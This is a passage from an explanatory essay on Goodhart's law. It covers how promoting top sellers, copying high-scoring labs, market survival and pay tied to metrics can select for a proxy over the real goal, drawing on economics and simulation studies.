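Error can also depend on value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, conclude that this dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when value and error both have thin tails. But it can matter a good deal at the cut-offs a manager might use. In an example from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), value follows a normal curve, and the score is exact for everyone except people within one standard deviation of the average, whose scores contain normal noise with a variance of 4. Raising the cut-off from 1 to 3 reduces the share of people who pass from about 37% to 5%, and lowers their mean value from 0.74 to 0.34, because most of the scores above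 3 belong to people near the average whose errors raised their scores.

### Promoting the best salespeople

The Peter principle is the idea that organisations promote people for being good at their present job until they reach one they cannot do. It comes from a satirical book that Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull published in 1969. Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, tested it using data on 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms between 2005 and 2011, including 1,553 promotions to manager. The data came from a company whose software calculates sales pay. The proxy is a worker's sales, and the target, at least to begin with, is how good a manager the worker would make.

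The researchers measured managerial quality by comparing the same worker's sales under different managers. A manager's "value added" is the average change in sales among workers who join or leave that manager's team, adjusted for the worker's experience and for conditions at the firm that month. A manager therefore gets no credit for inheriting a strong team. The measure is noisy, and it requires workers who have moved between managers, so the researchers could compare sales before promotion with value added as a manager for only 1,039 of the people promoted.

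Doubling a worker's sales, relative to colleagues at the same firm in the same month, raised the chance of promotion by about 32%. Yet among promoted workers, those with twice the sales before promotion had subordinates who sold about 6% less.

That comparison alone does not show that firms chose badly. A weak seller who wins promotion probably has some other strength that the firm noticed, while the weak sellers who were not promoted may have made poor managers. Comparing only promoted people could therefore make weak sellers look better at management than they are.

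To get round this, Benson and colleagues estimated the quality of borderline managers, those promoted only because their firm promoted unusually many people that month. They isolated the effect of such months using the firm's promotion rate outside the worker's own team. On a logarithmic scale where the average manager scores 0, borderline managers from the top third of sellers scored −0.50, meaning their subordinates sold about 40% less than under an average manager. Borderline managers from the middle third scored −0.02 and those from the bottom third 0.62. The last figure is imprecise, but chance alone would rarely produce differences this large (p = 0.004). A firm that cared only about managerial quality would not promote worse candidates from the top third over better ones from the bottom third.

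Regression to the mean doesn't explain the negative relationship between scores and later performance. The economist Edward Lazear had warned that people promoted after a lucky year will disappoint even if the firm has chosen correctly, but the highest scorers would still be the best candidates on average, as in the model of value plus luck. A lucky year for the whole team doesn't explain the result either, because it also held among managers who took over teams they had never worked in.

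Score and value therefore seem to have a negative covariance in these firms' promotions. The researchers predicted how each worker would perform as a manager, and found that the people promoted were slightly worse than randomly chosen teammates would have been. Promoting the worker predicted to be the best manager in each team would have raised subordinates' sales by about 30%.

It is less clear which trait makes strong sellers worse managers. Workers who had shared sales with more colleagues seemed to make better managers, and firms were more likely to promote "lone wolves" who shared none. But this evidence is weaker, and was not statistically significant in the comparison of borderline promotions. Working alone also can't fully explain the effect, since workers who collaborated more sold slightly more.

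### Are such promotions worth it?

Benson and colleagues do not conclude that the firms were making a mistake, because the hope of promotion may make the whole sales force work harder, including the many people who will never become managers. If so, the firm wants both good managers and high sales now, and it gives up the 30% in pursuit of the second. The estimate leaves out any effort that firms would lose by changing the rule, so the researchers treat it as the minimum the incentive would have to be worth to justify current practice.

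Several of their findings suggest that firms know about this trade-off. Firms give sales less weight in promotions when managers supervise larger teams, where a bad manager does more damage. Doubling the average team size weakens the link between sales and promotion by almost 30%. Firms that pay a larger share of earnings as commissions and bonuses also rely less on sales when promoting, presumably because they have less need to use promotion as a reward.

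Ignoring sales also has drawbacks. Workers who had outsold a promoted teammate were 23 percentage points less likely to be with the firm a year after the promotion than comparable colleagues who had not. Those who stayed sold less for about three months and then recovered. Sales are also harder to fake than collaboration, which workers could inflate by sharing credit with one another if promotion depended on it.

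None of this measures how much the prospect of promotion increases sales, which we would need to know to decide whether the firms were right. The data also include sales revenue but not margins, so we can't use them to calculate profit.

Another possible explanation is that firms exploit workers who overestimate their own prospects. In a model by the economists Matthias Fahn and Nicholas Klein, discussed in Marginal Revolution's *The Peter Principle and exploiting overconfident workers* (2025), firms move such workers into jobs they do badly and replace part of their wages with promises of a later career that most will never have. A poor match could then be profitable because it saves on wages, even if the promotion doesn't lead anyone to sell more.

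## Predicting the effect of copying winners over many rounds

Promoting the top scorers once only rearranges the people a firm already has. But if recruits then learn from those promoted, the next round of selection builds on the last.

The earlier branch has 80 straight sellers, who score 10 and are worth 10, and 20 pushers, who score 14 and are worth 6. Assume that a new cohort replaces the old one each round, and that each recruit copies a member of the old cohort with probability proportional to that member's score. The ratio of pushers to straight sellers then grows by a factor of 14/10 = 1.4 every round.

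| Round | Share of pushers | Mean score | Mean value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10.8 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 57% | 12.3 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 88% | 13.5 | 6.5 |
| 20 | over 99% | 14.0 | 6.0 |

If recruits copied their trainers exactly, the change would stop once everyone pushed, because there would be no differences left to select. But copying is rarely exact. If one recruit pushes a little harder than her trainer and scores 15, later recruits will tend to copy her, and then someone will score 16. After enough rounds, the branch may be selling in a way that nobody used at the start.

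The loss builds up over many rounds only under the same three conditions as natural selection: practices vary, the differences affect who gets copied, and the people who copy adopt the practice. If recruits learned nothing from their trainers, the mix of practices would return each round to whatever the labour market supplies, and the loss would not build up.

### A population of honest laboratories

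The standard model of this process, from Smaldino and McElreath's *The natural selection of bad science* (2016), simulates 100 laboratories that compete on the number of papers they publish. The number of papers is the proxy, and reliable knowledge is the target. No laboratory in the model cheats or even responds to the incentive.

Each lab has two inherited traits. Its power, W, is the probability that it recognises a true hypothesis when it tests one. Its effort, e, runs from 1 to 100 and stands for everything the lab does to avoid mistaking a false hypothesis for a true one. In the simplest version, each time step goes as follows:

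1. Each lab starts a study with probability h = 1 − 0.2 log10(e), so careful labs work more slowly.
2. The lab picks a new hypothesis, which has a 10% chance of being true.
3. If the hypothesis is true, the study gives a positive result with probability W. If it is false, the study still gives a positive result with probability W / (1 + (1 − W)e), the false-positive rate.
4. Journals publish every positive result and no negative ones. Each paper earns the lab one point.
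5. One lab closes. The program draws ten labs at random and removes the oldest.
6. One lab has a successor. The program draws ten labs again, and the one with the most points passes its traits to a new lab. Each trait that is free to evolve has a 1% chance of changing slightly on the way.

Power here describes the whole process of reaching a conclusion, not just the statistical test. A lab that declares every hypothesis true has a power of 1, but the formula then gives it a false-positive rate of 1 too, regardless of its effort.

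Smaldino and McElreath ran each version for a million steps and averaged 50 runs. When they fixed effort and let power evolve, power rose until the labs were declaring everything true. They regard this as unrealistic, since no real lab could get away with it. So they fixed power at 0.8, as if universities or journals enforced it, and let effort evolve, starting at 75. Effort collapsed, and most published findings were false.

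### What a lab gains by cutting corners

The two formulas show why. Suppose a lab with power 0.8 and effort 75 tests 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. It detects 8 of the true ones. Its false-positive rate is 0.8 / (1 + 0.2 × 75) = 5%, so it also gets positive results for 4.5 of the 90 false ones. That makes 12.5 publishable results, 36% of them false. The lab starts a study in 62.5% of time steps, so it publishes 0.625 × 0.125 = 0.078 papers per step.

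| Effort | Studies per step | False-positive rate | Papers per step | Share of papers that are false | True findings per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.625 | 5% | 0.078 | 36% | 0.050 |
| 15 | 0.765 | 20% | 0.199 | 69% | 0.061 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 67% | 0.680 | 88% | 0.080 |

Cutting effort from 75 to 1 multiplies a lab's output by 8.7. Working faster accounts for a factor of 1.6, and extra false positives account for the remaining factor of 5.4.

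The careless lab also publishes more true findings, 0.08 per step against 0.05, but it publishes 0.6 false ones alongside them, and readers can't tell which are which. Whether science is worse off therefore depends on how much harm a false finding does. On these figures, the careful lab contributes more if a false finding does at least about a twentieth as much harm as a true finding does good.

The change can happen gradually across many labs. Lowering effort from 75 to 74 raises output by about 0.6%, which no hiring committee would notice, but selection can slowly accumulate thousands of such changes. A lab in the model lasts about 100 time steps, so a million time steps is about 10,000 lab lifetimes. The model is therefore a better guide to the direction of change than to its speed.

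Smaldino and McElreath looked for evidence from real science in statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect. (Small samples lower power, so it mostly corresponds to effort in the model.) They gathered 44 reviews of papers published in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was only 0.24 and showed no sign of improvement, despite decades of appeals for larger studies. This suggests that something keeps rewarding small studies, but consistently low power is evidence that poor methods persisted, not that they got worse. Researchers who deliberately ran many small studies to get more papers would produce the same figures, and Smaldino and McElreath accept that reality is probably a mix of selection and deliberate gaming.

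### Replication and an error in the code

An obvious remedy is to have labs check each other's work. Smaldino and McElreath added replication to the model under conditions that favored it. Journals published every replication, whatever its result, and the lab that ran it earned half a point. The lab that had published the original finding gained a tenth of a point if the replication succeeded and lost 100 points if it failed.

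Effort still collapsed, though more slowly when the researchers made labs devote a fixed share of their studies to replication. Even a 50% share did not prevent the collapse.

To find out why, they ran a version without evolution, in which half the labs had an effort of 75 and half an effort of 15. With enough replication, the careful labs did better on average, but a few careless labs that were lucky enough never to be caught had the highest scores. Since the lab that reproduces is the best of ten, the top scores matter much more than the average. A firm that fines its staff for bad accounts but copies only its star sellers could have the same problem.

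Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) report in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* that when Kohrt rebuilt the model from its written description, without looking at the original code, four of the five figures of simulation results came out as before. The exception was the figure in which labs could inherit different rates of replication. In the original program, labs always used the starting rate of 1%, whatever rate they had inherited, so a lab's own rate had no effect on its success. The slow rise in replication that the original paper reported, to about 8%, was random drift, which went upwards because the rate started near zero and could not fall below it.

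With the error fixed, the average replication rate rises to nearly 100% after about 730,000 steps and then falls again. It rises because a replication always earns half a point, while a careful lab testing a new hypothesis has only a 12.5% chance of earning one point, so replicating earns four times as much on average. But a lab that only replicates gains nothing from care, because journals accept its papers whatever they find, so its effort drifts down. Ignoring the penalties, testing new hypotheses earns more on average once effort falls below about 3.6, because more than half of the tests then give positive results. Labs then return to new hypotheses with their careless methods, and the false-positive rate ends up at 67%, as in the original.

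Smaldino and McElreath (2023) confirmed the error in a correction to the paper and said that their conclusions stood. They are right about the end state, but the explanation changed. Effort at first falls because labs are replicating, not in spite of it. Paying per check creates another proxy, which can fail in the same way as the first.

The rule for choosing parents seems to matter less. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) let labs reproduce in proportion to their points instead of copying the best of ten. According to Kohrt and colleagues, this did not change the overall pattern.

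### When care also raises the score

All these results depend on effort never helping a lab to publish. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, changed that assumption. In their model, a lab that makes more effort also chooses better hypotheses, because it reads more widely or works out a theory before running the experiment. The chance that its hypothesis is true is

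P(true) = (b₀ + b₁(e − 1)) / e

where b₀ is the chance with minimum effort and b₁ the chance that a lab approaches with very high effort. In their main simulation these were 1% and 25%. Effort rose instead of falling, and false positives stayed close to the lowest rate that the methods allowed.

The next table applies their formulas to labs with the most effective methods and a minimum false-positive rate of 4%. It assumes that labs recognise every true hypothesis and that effort slows them down as much as in the original model.

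| Effort | Chance that the hypothesis is true | False-positive rate | Papers per step | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% | 1.000 | 99% |
| 2 | 13% | 7.8% | 0.186 | 34% |
| 4 | 19% | 5.3% | 0.205 | 18% |
| 7 | 22% | 4.7% | 0.210 | 14% |
| 20 | 24% | 4.2% | 0.200 | 12% |

Good practice is stable against small changes, because a lab with an effort of 7 publishes less if it becomes slightly more or slightly less careful. A slightly less careful lab picks more false hypotheses but still tests them well enough to reject most, so it has fewer results to publish.

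The good outcome is not stable against large changes. A lab that dropped straight to an effort of 1 and declared every hypothesis true would publish almost five times as much. Stewart and Plotkin found that this bad outcome is also always stable, so where a field ends up depends on where it starts. Replication alone does not solve the problem, but when labs can also improve their hypotheses, a fixed amount of replication makes the good outcome easier to reach.

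The result also depends on a single trait governing both how well a lab chooses hypotheses and how carefully it tests them. When Stewart and Plotkin gave every lab strong hypotheses regardless of effort, effort collapsed as before. If labs could choose hypotheses carefully but test them carelessly, careful testing would presumably disappear too, since on its own it only reduces output. In the bank, salespeople who research customers thoroughly may open more accounts and better ones, in which case copying the top scorers would spread good practice. But if staff can find promising customers without checking whether they need an account, selection will favour skipping that check.

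### How few people to copy

In the lab model, the score rewards the wrong thing, but repeated selection can also go wrong when the score measures the right thing with some noise. Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest*, using a model of biological evolution that translates easily to a sales force.

Suppose a bank has N salespeople, and each one's score is true skill plus luck. In every round, the K highest scorers each train an equal share of the next N recruits. A recruit inherits the trainer's skill, plus or minus a small random change, but not the trainer's luck. The noise ratio, μ, is the spread of those random changes divided by the spread of luck, so a small μ means a noisy score. Talyigás and colleagues measure how strict selection is by the exponent γ in K = N^γ. A lower γ means that fewer people train recruits.

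The mathematical results are based on the assumption that luck and the inherited changes follow Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails than a normal curve. When μ is below 1, stricter selection makes skill improve faster until γ reaches a critical value, and more slowly after that.

If luck is three times as spread out as the inherited changes, μ is 1/3 and the critical value is 1/2, so the best K is the square root of N. The formula for speed then becomes very simple. It is proportional to γ or to 1 − γ, whichever is smaller. For 10,000 salespeople, this gives:

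| People who train the next round | Share of staff | γ | Speed of improvement, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.75 | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.50 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 50% |

Talyigás and colleagues call the two sides of the peak "selection of the fittest" and "selection of the luckiest". With 1,000 trainers, the cut-off is low enough for the most skilled recruits to pass without special luck. The bank keeps its best methods but dilutes them by also copying many ordinary ones. With only 10 trainers, even the most skilled recruits need extraordinary luck to pass, and there are so few of them that it is very unlikely any will have it. Less skilled recruits are so much more numerous that some will be lucky enough to take the places, and the bank's best methods disappear before anyone can copy them.

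In a single round of selection with normally distributed luck, stricter selection was always better because only the average quality of the people chosen mattered. Over many rounds, it also matters whether the rare best methods survive to be improved on. Very strict selection makes the staff more alike. Talyigás and colleagues estimate that in the regime where luck matters most, any two individuals typically share an ancestor about 1/μ generations back. With μ at 1/3, two salespeople could trace their methods to the same person after about three rounds of training.

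Skill still improves even when luck affects results most, but more slowly than it could. This failure is milder than the one in the lab model, where selection makes research worse.

The table describes the limit for very large populations, which results approach extremely slowly as the population grows, so a bank with 10,000 salespeople should not take 1% as its target. The existence of a peak is more reliable, since one also appeared in simulations with 100,000 individuals, including some with normally distributed luck. If μ is greater than 1, the peak disappears, and choosing a handful of trainers works best. A bank that wants to copy only its stars should therefore first reduce the luck in its salespeople's scores, for example by averaging over more months.

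### From laboratories to firms

Firms have routines, which are similar to a lab's inherited methods. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that firms mostly follow these repeated patterns of behaviour and rarely work out the best choice case by case. Winter's *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016) distinguishes the written procedure, or "nominal routine", from what people actually do repeatedly. Only the latter counts as a practice here. A bank can rewrite its sales manual without changing how its staff sell, and a recruit can learn high-pressure selling from a colleague even when the manual forbids it.

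Winter also describes an experiment in which Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan found that pairs of people store a shared routine as procedural memory, the kind used for skills such as riding a bicycle. This would help explain how a practice can outlast the reasons for it.

Some evidence suggests that new firms inherit practices from old ones. Steven Klepper and Sally Sleeper studied spin-offs in the American laser industry and found that knowledge from the parent firm shaped the new firm at its start. Damon Phillips traced the founders of Silicon Valley law firms back to their former employers and found that firms in which women had held senior positions tended to produce new firms in which women did too. Founders therefore seem to carry over habits of running a firm as well as technical knowledge. Within a single company, staff can carry practices from branch to branch, as they did at Wells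 Fargo. These cases show inheritance, which is only one of the three conditions, and not that the practices that spread were the ones that scored best.

One difference between firms and the labs in the model is that a successful firm usually grows instead of founding copies of itself. This changes the arithmetic little, because a firm that doubles its staff spreads its practices about as much as two firms of the original size would.

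A bigger difference is that firms change their routines on purpose. Winter points out that managers deliberately design many routines. In some of Nelson and Winter's models, unprofitable firms search for better methods, whereas labs in the simulation change only by accident. How this affects a proxy depends on what sets off the search. A bank that rethinks its sales methods when profits fall may drop pushing, but a branch manager who rethinks them when the account count falls will probably discover pushing sooner.

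Deliberate change also speeds things up. Without it, practices that nobody yet uses have to arise through small copying errors, which is why the simulation needed thousands of lab lifetimes. No bank lasts that long. But sorting among practices that already exist took only about ten rounds in the branch example, and it takes only one schemer to add a new practice to the mix. As Smaldino and McElreath note, cheaters may invent a strategy that then spreads because it succeeds. (Oliver Braganza has built purposeful agents into a model of this kind.)

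Mistakes also do very little harm to the labs in the model unless someone replicates their work, and Smaldino and McElreath cite an estimate that less than 1% of psychological research is ever replicated. A bank eventually loses money on empty accounts, because they cost money to run and opening them annoys customers. But if head office bears those losses and copies the methods of whichever branch opens the most accounts, the branches are in much the same position as the labs, even if the bank as a whole has to make a profit to survive.

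## Judging what market survival selects for

The market evaluates banks much as a head office evaluates its branches, with firms as the agents and profit as the proxy. Banks that lose money for long enough close, whatever the reason, while banks that make money grow and attract imitators. Many economists have argued that this proxy works well enough for competition to eliminate bad business practices, which would include bad metrics inside firms.

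### The argument from survival

A manager can't know in advance which action will earn the most. Each action has a range of possible results. If one offers a higher average profit and another a smaller risk of ruin, the goal of maximising profit doesn't determine which to choose. Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that economists can still predict what kinds of firm they will see, because survival depends on whether a firm makes a profit, not on how it came to make it.

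Alchian imagined thousands of drivers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the drivers on that road are still travelling. If the petrol moves to another road, the pattern of traffic changes, although no driver has changed course. Similarly, suppose wages rise and every employer truthfully says they have not adjusted their workforce. Firms that already used fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive, and the average firm uses less labour.

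Alchian claimed only that profits go to firms that are better than their actual competitors, as a race goes to the fastest runner even if everyone is loafing. Profits also go to lucky firms. In an example Alchian took from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm that has lasted a century may therefore owe its survival to luck, and nobody can judge how much luck contributed without knowing how many firms started.

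In an often-quoted essay on economic method, Friedman (1953) went further and argued that a firm will prosper if its behaviour, for whatever reason, matches what a rational and well-informed profit maximiser would do. Otherwise it will lose resources until it closes, unless someone supplies more from outside. Friedman thought that asking businessmen how they make decisions was about as useful as asking octogenarians how they account for their long lives. On this view, economists can treat firms as if they maximised profit, even if no manager has ever tried to.

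### What the argument leaves out

In his 1964 doctoral dissertation, Winter tested Friedman's argument with simple models of an industry under selection. He found that the conclusion depended on several assumptions about inheritance, entry and speed that Friedman had not mentioned.

Friedman allowed that a firm's behaviour could come from "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot". But selection among firms, like selection among laboratories, can build only on behaviour that lasts, and a firm that sets the right price by chance this year may set the wrong one next year. Alchian argued that firms imitate whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a customary mark-up. Imitation passes behaviour from one firm to another, but it also spreads habits that did not contribute to the success.

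Entry matters because market selection can only act on methods that firms try. If no firm maximises profit, selection cannot favour one that does. New firms also keep arriving with untested methods, so an industry always contains some poor performers, even if competition keeps removing them.

Selection may also be too slow. In Alchian's example, the petrol might move again before the drivers on the wrong roads had run out of fuel. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes models by Carroll and Harrison in which competition takes a very long time to settle, and weaker strategies that become established early often survive against stronger ones.

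Changing prices cause a further problem. Blume and Easley (2007) explain in *Market Competition and Selection* that Nelson and Winter's model, in which profit maximisers take over, has fixed prices and gives all firms the same technology. If prices respond as some firms grow and others shrink, the most profitable way to run a firm may change. Blume and Easley showed in 2002 that such an economy may never settle down, and that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

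These objections do not show that competition achieves nothing. Winter (1987), in *Competition and Selection*, complained that economists used natural selection as an informal "crutch" for standard theory. In Winter's view, a good theory of the firm would explain when profit maximisation is a reasonable assumption.

### Profit as a proxy for what?

Even if the market selects strictly for profit, whether it selects well depends on the target.

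Owners are paid out of profits, so profit is a close proxy for their returns. But a firm that survives longer does not necessarily pay its owners more. Blume and Easley describe a model by Dutta and Radner in which owners choose how much of a firm's earnings to withdraw. Owners who want the most valuable stream of dividends leave only a limited reserve in the firm, so a long enough run of losses eventually exhausts it. Owners who only wanted the firm to last would withdraw less. The oldest firms in an industry may therefore be the ones that paid their owners too little.

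Profit is also some evidence of customers' welfare, since a firm cannot usually make money from things nobody will buy. John and colleagues contrast this with an apocryphal Soviet factory that was rewarded for the number of nails it made and turned out millions of flimsy ones. When the planners switched to weight, it made a single enormous nail, which customers would not have bought either. But people can also buy things that are bad for them, and John and colleagues suggest that some fast-food companies profit from foods that disrupt the signals between gut and brain.

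Technical efficiency, meaning how much a firm produces from given inputs, is easier to test. Studies usually find that more productive firms are more likely to survive, but most of these studies measure output by revenue. A firm that charges higher prices then looks more productive, even if it produces no more than its rivals from the same inputs.

### Efficient plants and profitable plants

Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2005), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, separated the two using American census records for eleven simple products, including concrete, white bread, coffee, cardboard boxes, petrol and ice. The census had recorded quantities as well as revenue for these products. They chose them because quality varies little from plant to plant.

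In their model, each plant has a profitability index:

index = demand advantage − cost per unit

The demand advantage is how much more customers will pay for this plant's product than for an ordinary one. A plant stays open only if its index reaches a cut-off set by the competition. Suppose customers will pay at most $58 a cubic yard for ordinary concrete, so the cut-off is −58. One plant makes concrete for $60 and has no demand advantage, so its index is −60 and it closes. Another has costs of $70 but is next to a building site where the builder will pay up to $73. Its demand advantage is $15, which makes its index 15 − 70 = −55, so it stays open even though it is less efficient than the plant that closed.

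Foster and colleagues analysed 17,669 plant records from censuses between 1977 and 1997. They measured physical productivity by the quantity a plant produced with its inputs, and revenue productivity by the revenue it earned with those inputs. On a logarithmic scale, revenue productivity is physical productivity plus price.

The two measures had a correlation of 0.75. But more efficient plants charged lower prices (a correlation of −0.54), apparently because they passed on some of their savings. Revenue therefore understates an efficient plant's advantage.

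Demand was harder to measure. Strong demand raises prices, so comparing prices with sales would make customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Foster and colleagues instead used only the price differences that came from efficiency. They used these to estimate how much a plant should sell at a given price, then treated any remaining difference in sales as demand specific to that plant, after allowing for the year and adding back the effect of local incomes.

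About 20% of plants closed in the five years between one census and the next. The table shows how much lower the chance of closing was for plants that were one standard deviation higher on each measure, considered separately.

| Measure | Fall in the chance of closing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Revenue productivity | 1.4 |
| Physical productivity | 1.0 |
| Price | 0.4 |
| Demand | 5.0 |

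The estimated effect of price is too small to distinguish from chance, because a high price may reflect either strong demand, which helps a plant survive, or high costs, which make survival less likely. When Foster and colleagues compared plants with the same physical productivity, the effect of price rose to 1.2 points. The effect of physical productivity rose to 1.6 points when they held price constant.

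The market selects for efficiency, but only as one part of profitability, and demand matters several times as much. A plant also keeps more of its demand advantage from one year to the next, about 91% compared with 79% of its advantage in physical productivity. This probably gives owners more reason to keep a plant with strong demand open.

Whether selection for demand is good for customers depends on where the demand comes from. Foster and colleagues could not tell whether it reflected a convenient location, small differences in quality or a lack of local competitors. Selection serves customers well if they choose a plant for its fresher bread, but not if they choose it because the next bakery is 100 miles away.

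### Why new plants look worse than they are

The same data show how a revenue measure can understate the productivity of new firms. When Foster and colleagues weighted plants by their revenue, new plants were about 10% more physically productive than established ones but charged about 5.5% less, so their advantage in revenue productivity was only about 4.5%. Compared with the oldest plants, they had no advantage in revenue productivity. New plants' prices were about 4% below those of the oldest plants, and the gap narrowed to 2% after five years and 1% after ten.

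This affects estimates of how much an industry gains from turnover. Productivity grew by about 5.1% over five years in the average industry. Replacing old plants with new ones contributed 1.3 points of that by the physical measure, but only 0.9 by the revenue measure. By either measure, at least 3.4 points came from improvements inside plants that stayed open, so selection among plants was not the main source of growth.

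The finding that new plants charge lower prices is less certain than the results on survival. When Foster and colleagues counted every plant equally, new plants charged almost the same as established ones and were only 1.7% more productive. Petrol accounts for 79% of the revenue in the sample, and only about 4% of refineries were new at any census, so a few refineries may explain much of the difference. Concrete accounts for 69% of the records. The effects on survival are similar whether plants are weighted equally or by revenue, so they are less likely to come from a single product. The products studied are physical goods of uniform quality, and efficiency may matter more or less in banking.

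### Investors with mistaken beliefs

A firm can survive losses if someone keeps lending it money, so selection among firms depends partly on selection among investors. For investors, wealth is the proxy and accurate beliefs are the target. In economics, the "market selection hypothesis" is the claim that markets weed out both firms that do not maximise profit and investors whose beliefs are wrong.

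De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann challenged the second half of this claim in 1990. They showed that noise traders, who trade on mistaken beliefs, can earn higher expected returns than accurate traders because they take more risk. As Blume and Easley point out, higher expected returns do not determine who survives. An investment that gains 80% or loses 50% with equal probability has an expected return of 15%, but someone who keeps reinvesting everything in it loses about 5% a round in the long run.

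In 1991 the same four economists went further and argued that overconfident traders can come to dominate a market where trading doesn't affect prices. In a simple example, a coin comes up heads 60% of the time and a bookmaker always pays even money. A cautious trader who knows the odds might stake 5% of their wealth on heads each time. An equally cautious trader who wrongly believes that heads comes up 89% of the time would stake 25%. In the long run, the first trader's wealth grows by about 0.9% a toss and the second's by about 1.9%, so the mistaken trader eventually owns nearly all of their combined wealth. The mistake helps because it offsets the caution that slows the accurate trader's growth.

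Blume and Easley object that these traders bet with a bookmaker rather than with each other, and the bookmaker's odds never move, however rich the mistaken trader becomes. In a market where the traders' own bets set the odds, the mistaken trader would make heads expensive, and the accurate one could profit by betting on tails.

Suppose the coin is fair, one trader knows this, and another thinks heads comes up 70% of the time. They bet against each other, each dividing their wealth between heads and tails in proportion to their beliefs. When heads comes up, the mistaken trader's wealth relative to the accurate trader's is multiplied by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. When tails comes up, it is multiplied by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. One head and one tail reduce this relative wealth to 84% of what it was, and 50 of each reduce it to about 1/6,000 of its starting value.

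Accurate beliefs win in general if three conditions hold:

- Markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible event at prices that their own trading determines.
- Everyone is equally patient.
- The economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds.

Under these conditions, patience affects who survives, but attitudes to risk don't. A trader's discount factor measures patience as how much they value future consumption relative to present consumption. In the example with the fair coin, the mistaken trader would win if their discount factor were more than about 9% higher than the accurate trader's.

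If markets are incomplete, accurate investors may lose even when everyone is equally patient. Optimists can push an asset's price so high that accurate investors see little point in saving and sensibly spend more now. The accurate investors' wealth then shrinks while the optimists keep investing. Someone who correctly expects a bank's shares to collapse may also have no affordable way to bet on it.

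An investor's wealth is good evidence of accurate beliefs only in markets where others can bet against those beliefs, and only once we account for how much each investor has saved. Firms with poor methods can keep raising money from investors who misjudge them.

### Does competition discipline a firm's own metrics?

John and colleagues argue that market selection puts a "hard constraint" on bad metrics inside firms. In their telephone sales example, salespeople who cut calls short reduce revenue, so the head of sales has a reason to change the metric. If the head of sales instead inflates revenue with an accounting trick, profit suffers and senior management has a reason to step in. If nobody acts, the firm may go bankrupt. John and colleagues call this a proxy cascade, because pressure at the top passes down through each level of the firm.

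Bad metrics can disappear because managers notice falling profits and correct them, or because the firms using them close. Evidence from manufacturing suggests that closures have only a weak effect. If a bad metric wasted 5% of a plant's inputs, estimates by Foster and colleagues imply that the plant's chance of closing within five years would rise by only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, from about 20%. A metric can therefore do a lot of damage for decades without putting a firm out of business.

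The cascade should work best when a bad metric reduces profit quickly, rivals have better metrics, and the people who feel the loss can trace it to the metric. The telephone calls probably meet these conditions, because revenue would drop within months and the department could listen to some of the calls.

Tracing a loss to its cause is often the hardest part. A bank's annual loss doesn't show which of its hundred metrics caused it. *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* (2024) points out that firms receive profits and losses, while individuals usually receive only what the firm's accounting and incentives pass on to them. Salespeople whose bonuses aren't reduced for opening empty accounts may never bear any of the loss.

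A bad metric may also survive in a company simply because the market has not yet had time to correct it, as John and colleagues accept. At Wells Fargo, the share of new accounts that customers had funded fell for seven years before it recovered, and the bank survived the scandal that followed. A practice may last ten years only because it has not yet ruined anyone, though economists have often treated a practice's existence in real companies as evidence that it is the best available.

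Market power weakens the constraint further. In the model by Foster and colleagues, the cut-off for survival is lower when customers cannot easily switch producers or when entry is expensive. Either condition protects high-cost firms, including those whose costs are high because of bad metrics. Size may protect them too. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes work by Barnett, who found that large surviving organisations generate weaker competition than small ones, as would happen if their size had shielded them from failure.

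External costs are a different problem because the cascade can work perfectly and still do harm. Suppose a factory scores its managers on cost per ton, and the cheapest method pollutes a river. The metric serves profit well, so nobody inside the firm has a financial reason to change it. A rival that also scores its managers on cleanliness will have higher costs and may close, so stronger competition makes the outcome worse. John and colleagues mention the standard remedy of taxing the damage. If the tax covers the full cost of the pollution, the dirty method becomes less profitable, and competition then works against it.

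## Predicting how employees respond to pay tied to a metric

In the models of selection, people keep working as they always have. When pay depends on a metric, some people will change what they do, and a manager who can list the ways to raise the score can often predict those changes.

The management scholar Steven Kerr collected cases of this in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975). In one, an insurance company judged how accurately its staff paid surgical claims by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders complain when underpaid but usually keep quiet when overpaid. The company also tracked the share of claims paid within two days, which discouraged staff from querying unclear bills. New recruits soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr put part of the blame on managers' fascination with objective measures.

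### Rewarding one task out of two

Kerr's cases show staff neglecting unmeasured work, but they don't establish how much a manager should pay for the work a firm can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) addressed that question in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, starting with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right even if the tests are accurate and teachers respond strongly to money.

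In their main model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and how burdensome the worker finds the work depends only on the total effort. Higher pay for one task therefore draws effort away from the others.

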